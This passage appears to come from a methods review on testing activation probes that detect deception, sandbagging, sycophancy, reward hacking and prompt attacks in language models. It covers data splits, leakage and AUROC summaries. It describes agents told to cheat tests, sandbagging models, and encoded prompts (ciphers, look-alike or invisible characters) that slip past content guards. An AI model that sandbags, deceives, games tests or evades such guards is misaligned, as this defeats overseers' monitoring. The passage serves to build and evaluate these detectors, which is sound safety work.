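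The sandbagging data contains a shortcut. Its prompts instruct the model to fail questions on hazardous science and answer ordinary ones correctly, so a question's topic nearly determines the label. The researcher found that a detector using only each question's source benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.95. This may be why sandbagging probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on new sandbagging examples, even on the 1B model.

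Yoo and Skapars got a much milder result with one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the five-model test. The probe reached 0.874 on the set in which the boss questions the trading bot. They used their own set of responses and took activations from layer 15, while the five-model test took them from a little over a quarter of the way through each model, which is about layer 9 in this one. Either difference could have affected the ranking, so the reversal may depend on the setup.

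### Averaging different tokens

The researcher who ran the five-model test suspected that averaging activations over the whole response made the probes sensitive to its format. The role-plays are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses contain reasoning, tags and a multiple-choice answer. In a follow-up, the researcher trained one probe on averages over all response tokens and another on averages over only the last four.

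Both probes then scored each of 912 sandbagging responses twice, once with the original text and once with that text replaced by "After considering the question, my answer is" and the selected answer. The researcher finalized the design using other models before running the main test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
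| All response tokens | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four response tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised one probe's AUROC and lowered the other's by a similar amount. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448). On the original text, using only the last four tokens changed the ranking from strongly reversed to slightly better than chance.

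This doesn't prove that format caused the reversal. The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that shows whether the model underperformed on purpose, so it changes the content as well as the format. In earlier tests, removing only the tags made no meaningful difference, and on Gemma-2-9B the fixed sentence had almost no effect on the probe that averaged all tokens.

### Deception with matching and different formats

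Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built five probes for each behaviour. Some used logistic regression, and others used the direction between the two class averages. The probes used the last token, a plain average over tokens, or learned token weights.

The deception training data closely follows the paired design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each pair has the same true statement after two different system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. The five probes had AUROCs between 0.948 and 1.000 on new pairs, but between 0.571 and 0.722 on two outside datasets pooled together.

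The two datasets behind the pooled figure gave very different results. AI Liar contains pairs of identical answers in different situations. For example, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt reveals whether this is true. The AUROCs on AI Liar ranged from 0.818 to 0.992, and four of the five were above 0.95. On role-plays, where the honest and deceptive answers are worded differently, they ranged from 0.554 to 0.706. Role-plays make up 742 of the 796 examples, so they dominate the pooled score.

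*Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, using an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tested each probe on the other two subjects. The probes transferred perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six tests. However, all three subjects share one prompt template, so the probes may have learned the template's structure.

### High-stakes conversations

A conversation is high-stakes if a model's answers or actions could have serious consequences, as when a user asks for urgent medical advice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise such conversations on about 8,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4o wrote the examples in four languages, with varied lengths, tones and styles. The team tested the probes on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes,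 social media posts about mental health and prompts that try to elicit harmful answers.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse, so the probe must have learned more than the vocabulary of the synthetic examples. Individual words could still cause false positives. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency".

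The team chose the type of probe using separate development examples from four of the six datasets. The other two datasets, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and mental health posts, were completely new. The probe did better than every comparison classifier except Llama-3.3-70B itself on the harmful-answer prompts. It did worse than nearly all the classifiers on the mental health posts, and the team could not explain why.

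GPT-4o labelled both the training and test examples, and the team dropped those with unclear labels. This probably made transfer easier, because the same rule for what counts as high stakes applied to every dataset. A gap remained, since adding just 32 examples from an outside dataset to the training data improved the probe's scores on that dataset. Although its AUROC was above 0.9, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

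Probes trained on newer synthetic data had similar results. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports mean AUROCs of 0.842, 0.878 and 0.900 for probes trained on 590 examples, depending on which of three language models wrote the examples.

Bajwa and Poesio took a sample of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data and trained their five probes on the 8B Llama model. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 on new synthetic examples, but from 0.686 to 0.774 on real chatbot conversations from one of the same six outside datasets. The drop was much larger at a strict threshold. At 1% FPR, the probe with learned token weights caught 94.4% of high-stakes examples in the synthetic data and 7.3% in the real conversations.

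### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In Bajwa and Poesio's examples, a professor states a belief and asks the model what it believes. The probe has to distinguish replies that endorse a false belief from honest replies, which include agreement with a true belief. Bajwa and Poesio trained the probe on four topics, including cities and translation, and tested it on arithmetic, which amounts to one fold of a leave-one-environment-out evaluation.

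The AUROCs fell only from 0.928–0.976 on the training topics to 0.802–0.879 on arithmetic. The arithmetic examples follow the same template as the others, so the test changed the topic but not the format. Even so, the best probe's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 86.2% to 20.0%.

### The results side by side

When a study reports several results, the table shows their range across probes, datasets or models. A dash marks a study without a matching in-distribution AUROC.

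| Study | Behaviour | Model | Environments | In-distribution AUROC | AUROC on unseen data | What was held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Prompt attacks | Gemma-3-27B | 17 | 0.999 | 0.920 | One dataset per fold |
| Fomin | Prompt attacks | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 0.996 | 0.912 | One dataset per fold |
| Fomin | Prompt attacks | Qwen-3.5-4B | 17 | 0.998 | 0.845 | One dataset per fold |
| Fomin | Prompt attacks | Qwen-3.5-2B | 17 | 0.998 | 0.829 | One dataset per fold |
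| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | – | 0.964–0.999 | Four of the five datasets |
| Five-model test | Deception | Llama and Gemma, 1B to 9B | 3 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.468 (mean) | Two of the three datasets |
| Yoo and Skapars | Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.869–0.950 | 0.606–0.874 | All datasets but role-plays |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.948–1.000 | 0.571–0.722 | Two datasets, pooled |
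| *Rift* | Deception | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | – | 1.000 | Two of the three subjects |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High stakes | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | – | 0.916 (mean) | Six outside datasets |
| Bajwa and Poesio | High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.885–0.996 | 0.686–0.774 | Real conversations |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.928–0.976 | 0.802–0.879 | One of five topics |

Only Fomin's rows come from a full leave-one-environment-out evaluation. The in-distribution scores for Yoo and Skapars come from probes trained on each target dataset.

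### Does model size explain the differences?

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their probes did worse than earlier ones because their model was smaller. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on role-plays, compared with 0.964 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on a 70B model. In detecting high stakes, their probe with learned token weights scored 0.755 on the real conversations. They give McKenzie and colleagues' score on the same dataset as about 0.96.

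McKenzie and colleagues repeated their high-stakes test on smaller models, so their results can be used to check this explanation. The mean AUROC was 0.916 on the 70B model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. From 70B to 8B, AUROC fell by an average of 0.029 per dataset, or 0.174 in total over the six datasets. Bajwa and Poesio's shortfall on just one of these datasets is about 0.205. If model size explained all of it, McKenzie and colleagues' 8B probe would have to beat their 70B probe, on average, on the other five. Some of the shortfall probably comes from other differences, such as the smaller training sample.

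The role-play comparison is even less direct because the two studies used different responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored their model's own answers, excluding the ambiguous ones. Bajwa and Poesio paired an honest and a deceptive answer for every scenario.

Other results also suggest that model size has a limited effect on the gap. Fomin's held-out AUROC was 0.912 on the 8B Llama model and 0.910 on the 70B one. In the five-model test, AUROCs for transfer from role-plays to sandbagging were 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 on the three Llama models, from smallest to largest. Fomin's two smallest models had the largest gaps, but both are Qwen models, so the cause could be the model family rather than size. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar difference between families. Lie detectors trained on one dataset transferred reasonably well to another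 on Llama models, but on Qwen models they wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies.

### Does similarity of format explain them?

There is better evidence that similarity between the training and test data matters, from two comparisons in which model size can't explain the difference. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression probe with averaged tokens scored 0.974 on AI Liar and 0.706 on role-plays, with the same model, layer and training data. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues changed only the training data, from instructed pairs to role-plays, their results on sandbagging became much worse.

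Fomin's test that holds out whole categories of attack also supports this. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts on average when he held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. Holding out all the jailbreak datasets together, rather than one at a time, changed the detection rate by only one point, perhaps because those datasets have less in common. In one case, similar training data hurt the probe, whose detection rate on the LLMail attacks was 9.9 points higher when the other datasets of hidden instructions were also missing from training.

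Format is hard to separate from the definition of the behaviour, though. Like Bajwa and Poesio's training data, AI Liar uses identical answers, and its answers are deceptive because of the situation rather than the wording. Role-plays differ in both respects. McKenzie and colleagues' results also show that a probe can transfer well to data in very different formats. The variety of their synthetic examples and the use of GPT-4o to label everything may both have helped, but their experiments don't separate the two effects.

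### Does it matter whether the behaviour is visible in the text?

A behaviour that is obvious in the text might be easier for a probe to detect in a new environment, but that is not enough for good transfer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say the deception in their data is generally obvious from the full transcript, and GPT-4o detected it about as well as their probe did. The small models in the five-model test were given the same responses, but their probes mostly failed to transfer. Prompt attacks are also present in the text, and the gap there is still large.

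In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers are identical, so the probes did not need a visible difference in the tokens they scored. But the activations on those tokens still carry information from the system prompt, and anyone who reads that prompt can tell which answer is the lie. None of these studies tested transfer to deception that a careful reader of the whole transcript would miss, so it remains open whether transfer requires the deception to be visible in the transcript.

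## Setting up the folds and choosing settings inside them

A held-out score is only as good as the division behind it. The test environment has to be new in the way that deployment will be new, and it must have no influence on the probe or its settings. In outline, the procedure is:

```
choose the unit to hold out
merge environments that share prompts, templates or tasks
give related examples the same group ID
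    (near-copies, versions of one prompt, steps of one episode)

for each environment T:                     # test
    for each setting s:
        for each other environment V:       # validation
            train with s on all environments except T and V,
                skipping any group that appears in T or V
            record the AUROC on V
        average the AUROCs for s over all V
    pick the setting with the highest average
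    train with it on all environments except T,
        skipping any group that appears in T
    record the AUROC on T

report the AUROC and the chosen setting for every T
```

A setting is one combination of layer, token position and regularisation strength (how heavily training penalises large weights). For probes that train in many small steps, it also includes when to stop. Rescaling the activations is part of training, so the averages and standard deviations it uses must come from the training environments alone. Yoo and Skapars follow this rule by standardising their test data with statistics from the role-plays. An environment with only one class needs a different score, such as accuracy at a fixed threshold.

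### Choosing the unit to hold out

Which unit to hold out depends on what will be new when the probe is in use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, calls this the decisive design choice. In one of its examples, a classifier of brain recordings was 97.0% accurate when segments from the same people appeared in training and testing, and 71.0% accurate on new people. In another, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 76.7% when whole medical centres were held out. The higher figures are correct for new recordings from people and centres in the training data, but too high for a clinic that will see new patients.

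A single safety dataset can offer several units for dividing it into folds. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects records of AI agents cheating on command-line tasks. Each task comes with automatic tests, and a prompt told the agents to pass them without solving the task as intended. The collection has 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate runs.

| Unit held out | Number | What the score measures | Complication |
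|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 331 | Detection on new tasks from familiar benchmarks and agents | All runs of a task must stay together |
| Source benchmark | 5 | Detection on tasks from a new benchmark | Three of the benchmarks share tasks |
| Agent model | 3 | Detection of hacks by a new agent | The agents attempted largely the same tasks |
| Type of exploit | 11 | Detection of a new way of cheating | Most hacks have more than one type |

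Holding out an agent is worthwhile if agents cheat in different ways, and there is some evidence that they do. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' commentary and asked a language model to judge the remaining actions, its AUROC was 0.95 on hacks by GPT-5.4 and 0.88 on hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The held-out agent is the model that wrote the text. An activation probe still needs the same model to read the text in every fold, because the probe's weights apply only to that model's activations.

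Holding out one type of exploit is difficult because a hack can have more than one type, and the average is about 1.8. The researcher must drop every hack with the held-out label from training, whatever other labels it has. Dropping the most common type, programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic, would remove 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks. The legitimate runs have no exploit type, so the researcher has to divide them in some other way, such as by task.

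In Fomin's prompt-attack data, holding out whole categories instead of single datasets lowered the pooled AUROC by 2.8 points. A team should hold out categories if it expects new types of attack, and datasets if it expects familiar attacks from new sources. Category averages can mask large differences between datasets. Among attacks hidden in material the model reads, the probe caught nearly all of those in InjecAgent, but its accuracy on BIPIA was only 63%.

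### Merging environments and grouping examples

Environments with different names can share many of their tasks. In Terminal Wrench, 88 of the 89 tasks in terminal-bench 2.0 also appear in the original TerminalBench, so holding out either one would test a detector mostly or partly on tasks it had trained on. A third benchmark shares 20 of its 70 tasks with the original. Merging these three benchmarks into one environment leaves only three environments in total, and one of them, SETA, contains two thirds of the hacks. When SETA is held out, the detector would have only the remaining third to train on.

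Environments that share a prompt or template should also be treated as one, as Fomin did by merging two sets of password attacks. By the same standard, the three subjects in *Rift* form one environment. *Rift* suggests that a stricter test would change the format of the deception.

Fomin recommends checking the choice of datasets with a classifier that predicts the source of each example, which can help with borderline cases. If the classifier often confuses two datasets, they may be too similar to count as separate environments. High accuracy does not prove that a fold is hard, though, since two datasets can differ in an obvious but irrelevant way, such as their headers.

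The next step is to look for near-duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing text. To find inexact ones, a researcher can convert each text to a vector with an embedding model and inspect the closest pairs across environments. Giving near-duplicates the same group ID is enough to keep them from being split between training and test, because the procedure then skips the training copy whenever the other copy is in the test environment.

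Grouping also affects the in-distribution score. The medical guide describes a classifier of eye scans whose accuracy fell from 95.0% to 81.5% once both eyes of each patient stayed on the same side of the split. If a researcher splits groups across training and test data in the in-distribution test but not in the held-out test, part of the transfer gap will come from that mistake.

Splitting a group between the training and test folds can raise or lower the score. A patient's two eyes often have the same diagnosis, so training on one helps a model classify the other. In paired deception data, each statement appears once with each label, so a probe that learns a statement's label in training can get the other copy wrong, which lowers the score. Bajwa and Poesio avoid both problems by keeping pairs together when they cross-validate.

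### A leak through shared prompts

Holding out an environment is not enough if the same items appear in every environment. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its own study of content guards, language models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. It examines why encoded attacks get past two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. A guard might fail to read the hidden request, or might read it and still label it safe.

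The team took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and rewrote each in 19 ways. Some versions used ciphers, while others replaced letters with look-alike characters or inserted invisible characters between them. They then trained a linear probe on the guard's activations to separate harmful from harmless plain-text prompts, and tested it on the encoded versions without retraining.

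The highest AUROC was 0.985, for look-alike characters in Llama Guard. The probe had been trained on the same prompts, though not in this encoding. With so few training examples, the probe fits their labels perfectly. If an encoded prompt produces activations similar to those of its plain version, the probe can label it correctly without detecting anything that harmful prompts have in common.

To hold out the prompts as well, the team trained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. The AUROC fell from 0.985 to an average of 0.845 over 200 random splits.

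Part of this drop could come from training on half as much data, so the team also scored the same probes on encoded versions of their training prompts. For seven combinations of guard and surface encoding, the AUROC was 0.147 to 0.238 higher on these prompts than on new ones. The training set was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

The repeated splits guard against a lucky or unlucky division of such a small collection. For one encoding in Llama Guard, the held-out AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits. But all 200 splits reuse the same 200 prompts, so their spread is not a confidence interval for new prompts.

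The leak also changed the study's main finding. For text with invisible characters, the estimated number of harmful prompts that Llama Guard read but failed to block fell from 17 to 8 per 100, and the number for WildGuard fell from 23 to 7.

The team's earlier controls had not detected this leak because it occurs only when a prompt remains recognisable in the activations, and those controls used encodings that the guards' underlying models could not decode. On those encodings, the advantage of familiar prompts was at most 0.048. A better warning was that a probe cross-validated on new plain-text prompts reached only 0.935 at the same layer and position, since there is no good reason for a probe to do better on disguised text than on the plain text it was trained on.

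When every environment contains the same items, skipping shared groups would leave nothing to train on, so the researcher has to split the items as well as the environments, as Zhang and colleagues did. An image benchmark had a similar leak because its environments showed the same 1,000 handwritten digits at different angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) fixed it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by giving each angle its own digits.

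### What a split by task can support

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* builds its detector on Terminal Wrench. A small transformer converts the text of an agent's run into a vector, which logistic regression then classifies. The paper splits the data by task into 5,689 runs for training, 735 for validation and 690 for testing, so no task appears in more than one part.

This split supports a claim about new tasks, because the detector's test AUROC of 0.947 can't come from having seen other runs of the same task. It doesn't show how well the detector would work on new agents, which the paper lists as untested, because runs by the same three agents are in both the training and test data. The split doesn't hold out any benchmark either. All the hacks also came from agents that had been told to look for them, so the score is only weak evidence of how well the detector would work on agents that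 start cheating on their own.

A split by task also can't expose a shortcut that exists in every task. Before release, a language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hacking runs to remove references to hacking, but the other runs kept their original wording. A probe could therefore use traces of the rewriting to predict the label, even on tasks it wasn't trained on.

The detector depends heavily on the text around the agent's actions. Its AUROC fell to 0.621 when its input was only tool calls and terminal output. A version trained from the start without the agents' reasoning reached 0.763. An agent's reasoning is real evidence of what it is trying to do, so these results don't show that the detector uses traces of the rewriting. Rewriting the legitimate runs with the same language model and repeating the test would help show whether it does.

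Testing a probe on new agents with this dataset would mean training it on two agents' runs, testing it on the third's, and keeping the test tasks out of training. Otherwise, the probe would be tested on a new agent but with items already used in training, as in the content-guard study.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

Selection, like training, must not use the held-out data. The medical guide gives an extreme example in which the labels are random, so no classifier can truly be more than 50% accurate. Choosing the input features on all the data before cross-validation gave an estimated accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them again inside each training set gave 51.7%.

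Nested selection applies this rule to whole environments. Suppose there are eight environments, A to H, and A is the test environment. The researcher trains a probe with the first setting on C to H and scores it on B, then trains on B and D to H and scores it on C, and so on until each of the other seven has been used once for validation. After doing the same for every setting, the researcher picks the setting with the best average score, trains a probe with it on B to H, and scores that probe once on A.

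With 20 settings, each test environment needs 7 × 20 = 140 fits for selection and one final fit. The total is

8 × 7 × 20 + 8 = 1,128

The first term follows the general formula in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which multiplies the number of outer folds, inner folds and settings. In this design, half of the selection fits are repeats, because testing on A and validating on B leaves the same six training environments as the reverse. A researcher who saves each fitted probe and scores it on both held-out environments needs only 560 selection fits, or 568 fits in all.

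Even 1,128 fits take little compute when the probes are linear. The language model processes each text only once, and the researcher saves its activations at every layer and position being considered. At two bytes per number, 10,000 activation vectors from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct take up about 82 megabytes. Fomin reports that each of his logistic regression folds finished in minutes on about 100,000 training prompts.

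Fine-tuned detectors take longer to fit than probes, because training changes the network and each fit has to process the texts again. The small transformer in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained for 15 hours on a laptop. At that rate, 1,128 fits would take almost two years on the same machine, and 568 would take almost one. Researchers using such detectors may have to compare only two or three settings, or choose the settings in advance using unrelated data.

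A design that needs less compute reserves one environment for selection and leaves its score out of the test results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each training dataset, the probe from the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate dataset went on to other tests. This keeps selection separate from later testing, but the choice of layer depends on one environment. That environment also came from the same benchmark as some of the training data, which may have favoured layers suited to the benchmark's format.

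Nested selection gives one score per environment, and different folds may use different settings. The scores therefore measure the whole procedure, including selection, rather than a single finished probe. To build the probe for deployment, the researcher repeats the selection with all eight environments, which takes 8 × 20 = 160 fits, plus one final fit on all the data. If selection gave very different layers across folds, the final choice of layer deserves little confidence.

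Selecting layers on validation data does not remove real differences between them. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, middle layers kept a real advantage in 11 of 36 cases after this selection.

### Three selection methods from image classification

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to choose settings when the test environment is new. Their experiments used image datasets divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They compared nine training methods on seven datasets, tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 neural networks.

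The table shows average test accuracy for the simplest training method, which minimises error over all the training data. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a shortcut that changes between environments.

| Selection method | Picks the setting that does best on | Assumes that | Seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-back examples from the training environments, pooled | New environments resemble the training ones | 67.0% | 69.5% |
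| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Each training environment in turn, when it is left out | All environments come from one wider population | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Examples from the test environment | Labels from the test environment are available | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark, because it uses labels from the environment that should be unseen. They included it to see how much selection could improve, limited it to 20 evaluations on the test environment, and did not use it to choose a stopping point. Its lead of about two points suggests that better selection could still improve results.

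Training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation on several datasets. Most of the difference in the overall averages comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy was 52.0% with training-domain validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. On the other six datasets, the methods differ by less than a percentage point on average. The gap on Colored MNIST is probably large because the dataset has only three environments. With one held out for testing and one for validation, each network trains on a single environment, learns its colour shortcut and may fail on the validation environment. Its validation score is then a poor guide to how the same setting would work with two training environments.

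Both methods choose settings without using the test environment, so neither inflates the final score. They differ in how good a setting they find. One reason to prefer the leave-one-out version for safety probes is that in-distribution scores are often too close to perfect to rank the settings. However, the image results suggest that this version may not work better in practice, and none of the probe studies described so far compares the two methods directly.

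The number of environments should affect the choice. With eight, each validation probe trains on six and the final probe on seven, so the validation scores are a reasonable guide. With the three deception environments (role-plays, trading reports and sandbagging), each validation probe would train on only one, which is the same problem as in Colored MNIST. In that case it is safer to fix the settings in advance or choose them by in-distribution validation. Bajwa and Poesio use in-distribution validation, picking the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data.

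Later work has tried to find a better way to choose models than validation accuracy. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, argue that the model with the highest accuracy on the training environments may represent those environments more differently from one another, which can hurt its accuracy on a new one. Their selection score combines classification error with a measure of that difference. Across 12 training methods, it chose a more accurate model than validation accuracy did for seven methods on one dataset, eight on a second and nine on a third. But it made some results several points worse, and its weighting has to be set by hand.

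### Fomin's choice of layers

Fomin chose each language model's layer and token position by held-out accuracy, which is a form of oracle selection. This tends to raise his held-out scores, so correcting it would probably strengthen his conclusion that cross-validation is too optimistic. His main Llama-3.1-8B results are less affected because he reports the final layer as a conventional default, even though another layer did slightly better.

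Fomin used one layer for 17 datasets, so the bias is probably smaller than it would be if he had chosen a separate layer for each. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on images by comparing oracle selection with selection on the training environments. Oracle selection had an advantage of 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points when settings were chosen for one test environment at a time. The advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when one setting had to serve three test environments.

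Even so, a single dataset can determine the choice. Fomin published accuracies for seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 27 at the last token of the user's message had the highest accuracy weighted by dataset size, at 82.3%. If the choice excludes the email attacks in LLMail, the best combination is layer 31 at the last token of the whole prompt. It catches 29.1% of the LLMail attacks, compared with 84.0% for the first combination.

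Repeating this calculation for every dataset, so that no dataset is used to choose its own layer, gives an overall accuracy of about 77%. The chosen layer changes only for LLMail, so the whole drop of about five points comes from that dataset. This only approximates nested selection, because the probes scored on the other datasets were still trained on LLMail.

The same bias can enter before an experiment begins. Yu and colleagues warn that a researcher may use test results to narrow the list of settings and then follow a correct procedure with the shorter list. Borrowing a setting from earlier work can have the same effect. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC across domains in an earlier study of the same language model. If that study tested on any of the same environments, the results on those environments would have influenced the choice.

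### Small environments

Some studies hold out only their largest environment because scores on small ones are unstable. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, predict whether pedestrians and cyclists will go straight, turn or stop, and define environments by rainfall and time of day. Their training environments range from 97 to 4,396 examples. They held out one large environment, where their model was 80.6% accurate, compared with 84.0% on an ordinary test set.

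That result covers only one change of conditions, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The largest environment may also be an unusual one to hold out. It could represent the most typical conditions, which would make the test easy, but holding it out also removes the most training data.

For probes, a better compromise is to set a minimum number of positives and negatives before looking at any scores, and to hold out every environment that meets it. Smaller environments can stay in the training data in every fold. If several of them share a format and a labelling rule, the researcher can merge them into one environment large enough to test.

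Small environments can also distort nested selection. The procedure weights every validation environment equally, so a few unusual examples in a tiny one can determine which layer is selected. Leaving tiny environments out of validation avoids this, and the probe can still be trained on them.

### Checking for faults

One way to check for leakage is to replace the test environment's activations with random numbers and run everything again. The chosen setting and the final weights should stay exactly the same. If they change, test data has reached the training or the selection.

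The other check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure many times, which should give an average AUROC close to 0.5. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses 200 shuffles per layer for a probe that could fit any labels perfectly, since it has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. All versions of a prompt should get the same shuffled label. If each version gets its own label, a leak like the one in the content-guard study will stay hidden, because the label of the plain prompt no longer predicts the label of its encoded version.

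Neither check will find a shortcut that is present in every environment. The table lists signs of particular faults.

| Fault | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out unit is too small | The score drops sharply when a larger unit, such as a whole category, is held out | Hold out whatever will be new in deployment |
| Two environments share a template or tasks | Both score unusually well when held out separately, and worse when held out together | Merge them |
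| The same items appear in several environments | The held-out score is higher than a cross-validated score on new items from the training environments | Split the items as well as the environments |
| Near-duplicates cross the boundary | The score changes when the closest matches are removed from training | Give them the same group ID |
| In-distribution validation splits pairs or episodes | The in-distribution score changes when groups stay together | Use the same groups in both tests |
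| The test environment influenced the settings | The score drops when selection uses only the other environments | Use nested selection |
| Rescaling or feature selection used all the data | The final weights change when random numbers replace the test data | Fit these steps on the training environments |
| Only one class was rewritten or cleaned | The score drops when both classes get the same treatment | Process both classes in the same way |
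| A test environment is too small | Its score changes a lot when a few examples are removed | Merge it with similar ones, or keep it for training only |

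## Averages, pooled scores and thresholds across folds

Leave-one-environment-out evaluation gives one result per environment, and there are two common ways to combine them. The per-environment average is the mean of the AUROCs computed within each held-out environment. Pooled AUROC is a single AUROC computed over all the held-out examples. Either can be much higher than the other.

### Averaging and pooling

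Suppose a probe gives the following scores in two held-out environments, each with the same number of positives and negatives.

| Environment | Score of every positive | Score of every negative | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The average AUROC across folds is 1.0. Pooling the scores also compares examples from different environments, and the positives from B (0.5) score below the negatives from A (0.7). This puts a quarter of all positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

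Pooling can also make a probe look better than it is. If every example in A is positive and every example in B is negative, a probe that detects only the environment can have a pooled AUROC of 1.0, as in the earlier example of role-plays and trading reports.

In general, pooled AUROC is a weighted average over all combinations of environments:

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ Nⱼ / P N) · Aᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the number of positives in environment i, Nⱼ is the number of negatives in environment j, and P and N are the totals. Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a random positive from i scores higher than a random negative from j. Only the terms with i = j measure ranking within an environment. With ten environments of the same size and class balance, those terms together have a tenth of the total weight.

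In prompt-attack data, pairs from the same dataset can have much less weight in the pooled AUROC, because many datasets contain only one class. Based on the dataset sizes Fomin lists, about 2% of the pairs behind his pooled AUROC of 0.912 come from the same dataset. The rest compare an attack from one dataset with a harmless prompt from another. Within the six datasets that contain both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

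The pooled scores also come from different probes. Each fold's probe has its own weights and constant, so a score of 0.7 in one fold may not mean the same as 0.7 in another. Pooled AUROC therefore doesn't describe any single probe that a developer could deploy. A researcher can measure how well one probe ranks examples across several new environments by holding out all of those environments together.

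Even when one detector scores everything, the choice of summary can change which detector looks best. *RH-Detect* compares language models as judges of reward hacking, without training them. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest pooled AUROC (0.962, against 0.960 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), but Gemini had the higher average over sources (0.951 against 0.943). Pooling lowered GPT-5 Nano's AUROC from an average of 0.857 to 0.817.

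### Five probes on 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) mainly studies how typing errors affect probes, but it also reports a leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, only seven of which contain both attacks and harmless prompts. The team tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe | How it uses the user's message | Average AUROC, 7 datasets | Pooled AUROC, 7 datasets | Accuracy, 29 datasets |
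|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token only | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Mean linear | Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP (a small neural network) | Average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | Learned weighting of all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | Strongest responses among all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

In ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The best held-out average of any probe was 0.918.

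A different probe ranks first under each summary. The MLP beats the linear probe on average but has a much lower pooled AUROC. David and colleagues conclude that the MLP still ranks prompts fairly well within a dataset, but that its scores are not comparable across folds. In only about an eighth of the pooled pairs do both prompts come from the same dataset, so differences in score scale between folds have a large effect on the pooled AUROC.

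The choice of held-out dataset affected AUROC more than the choice of probe did. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets, compared with 0.0001 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation.

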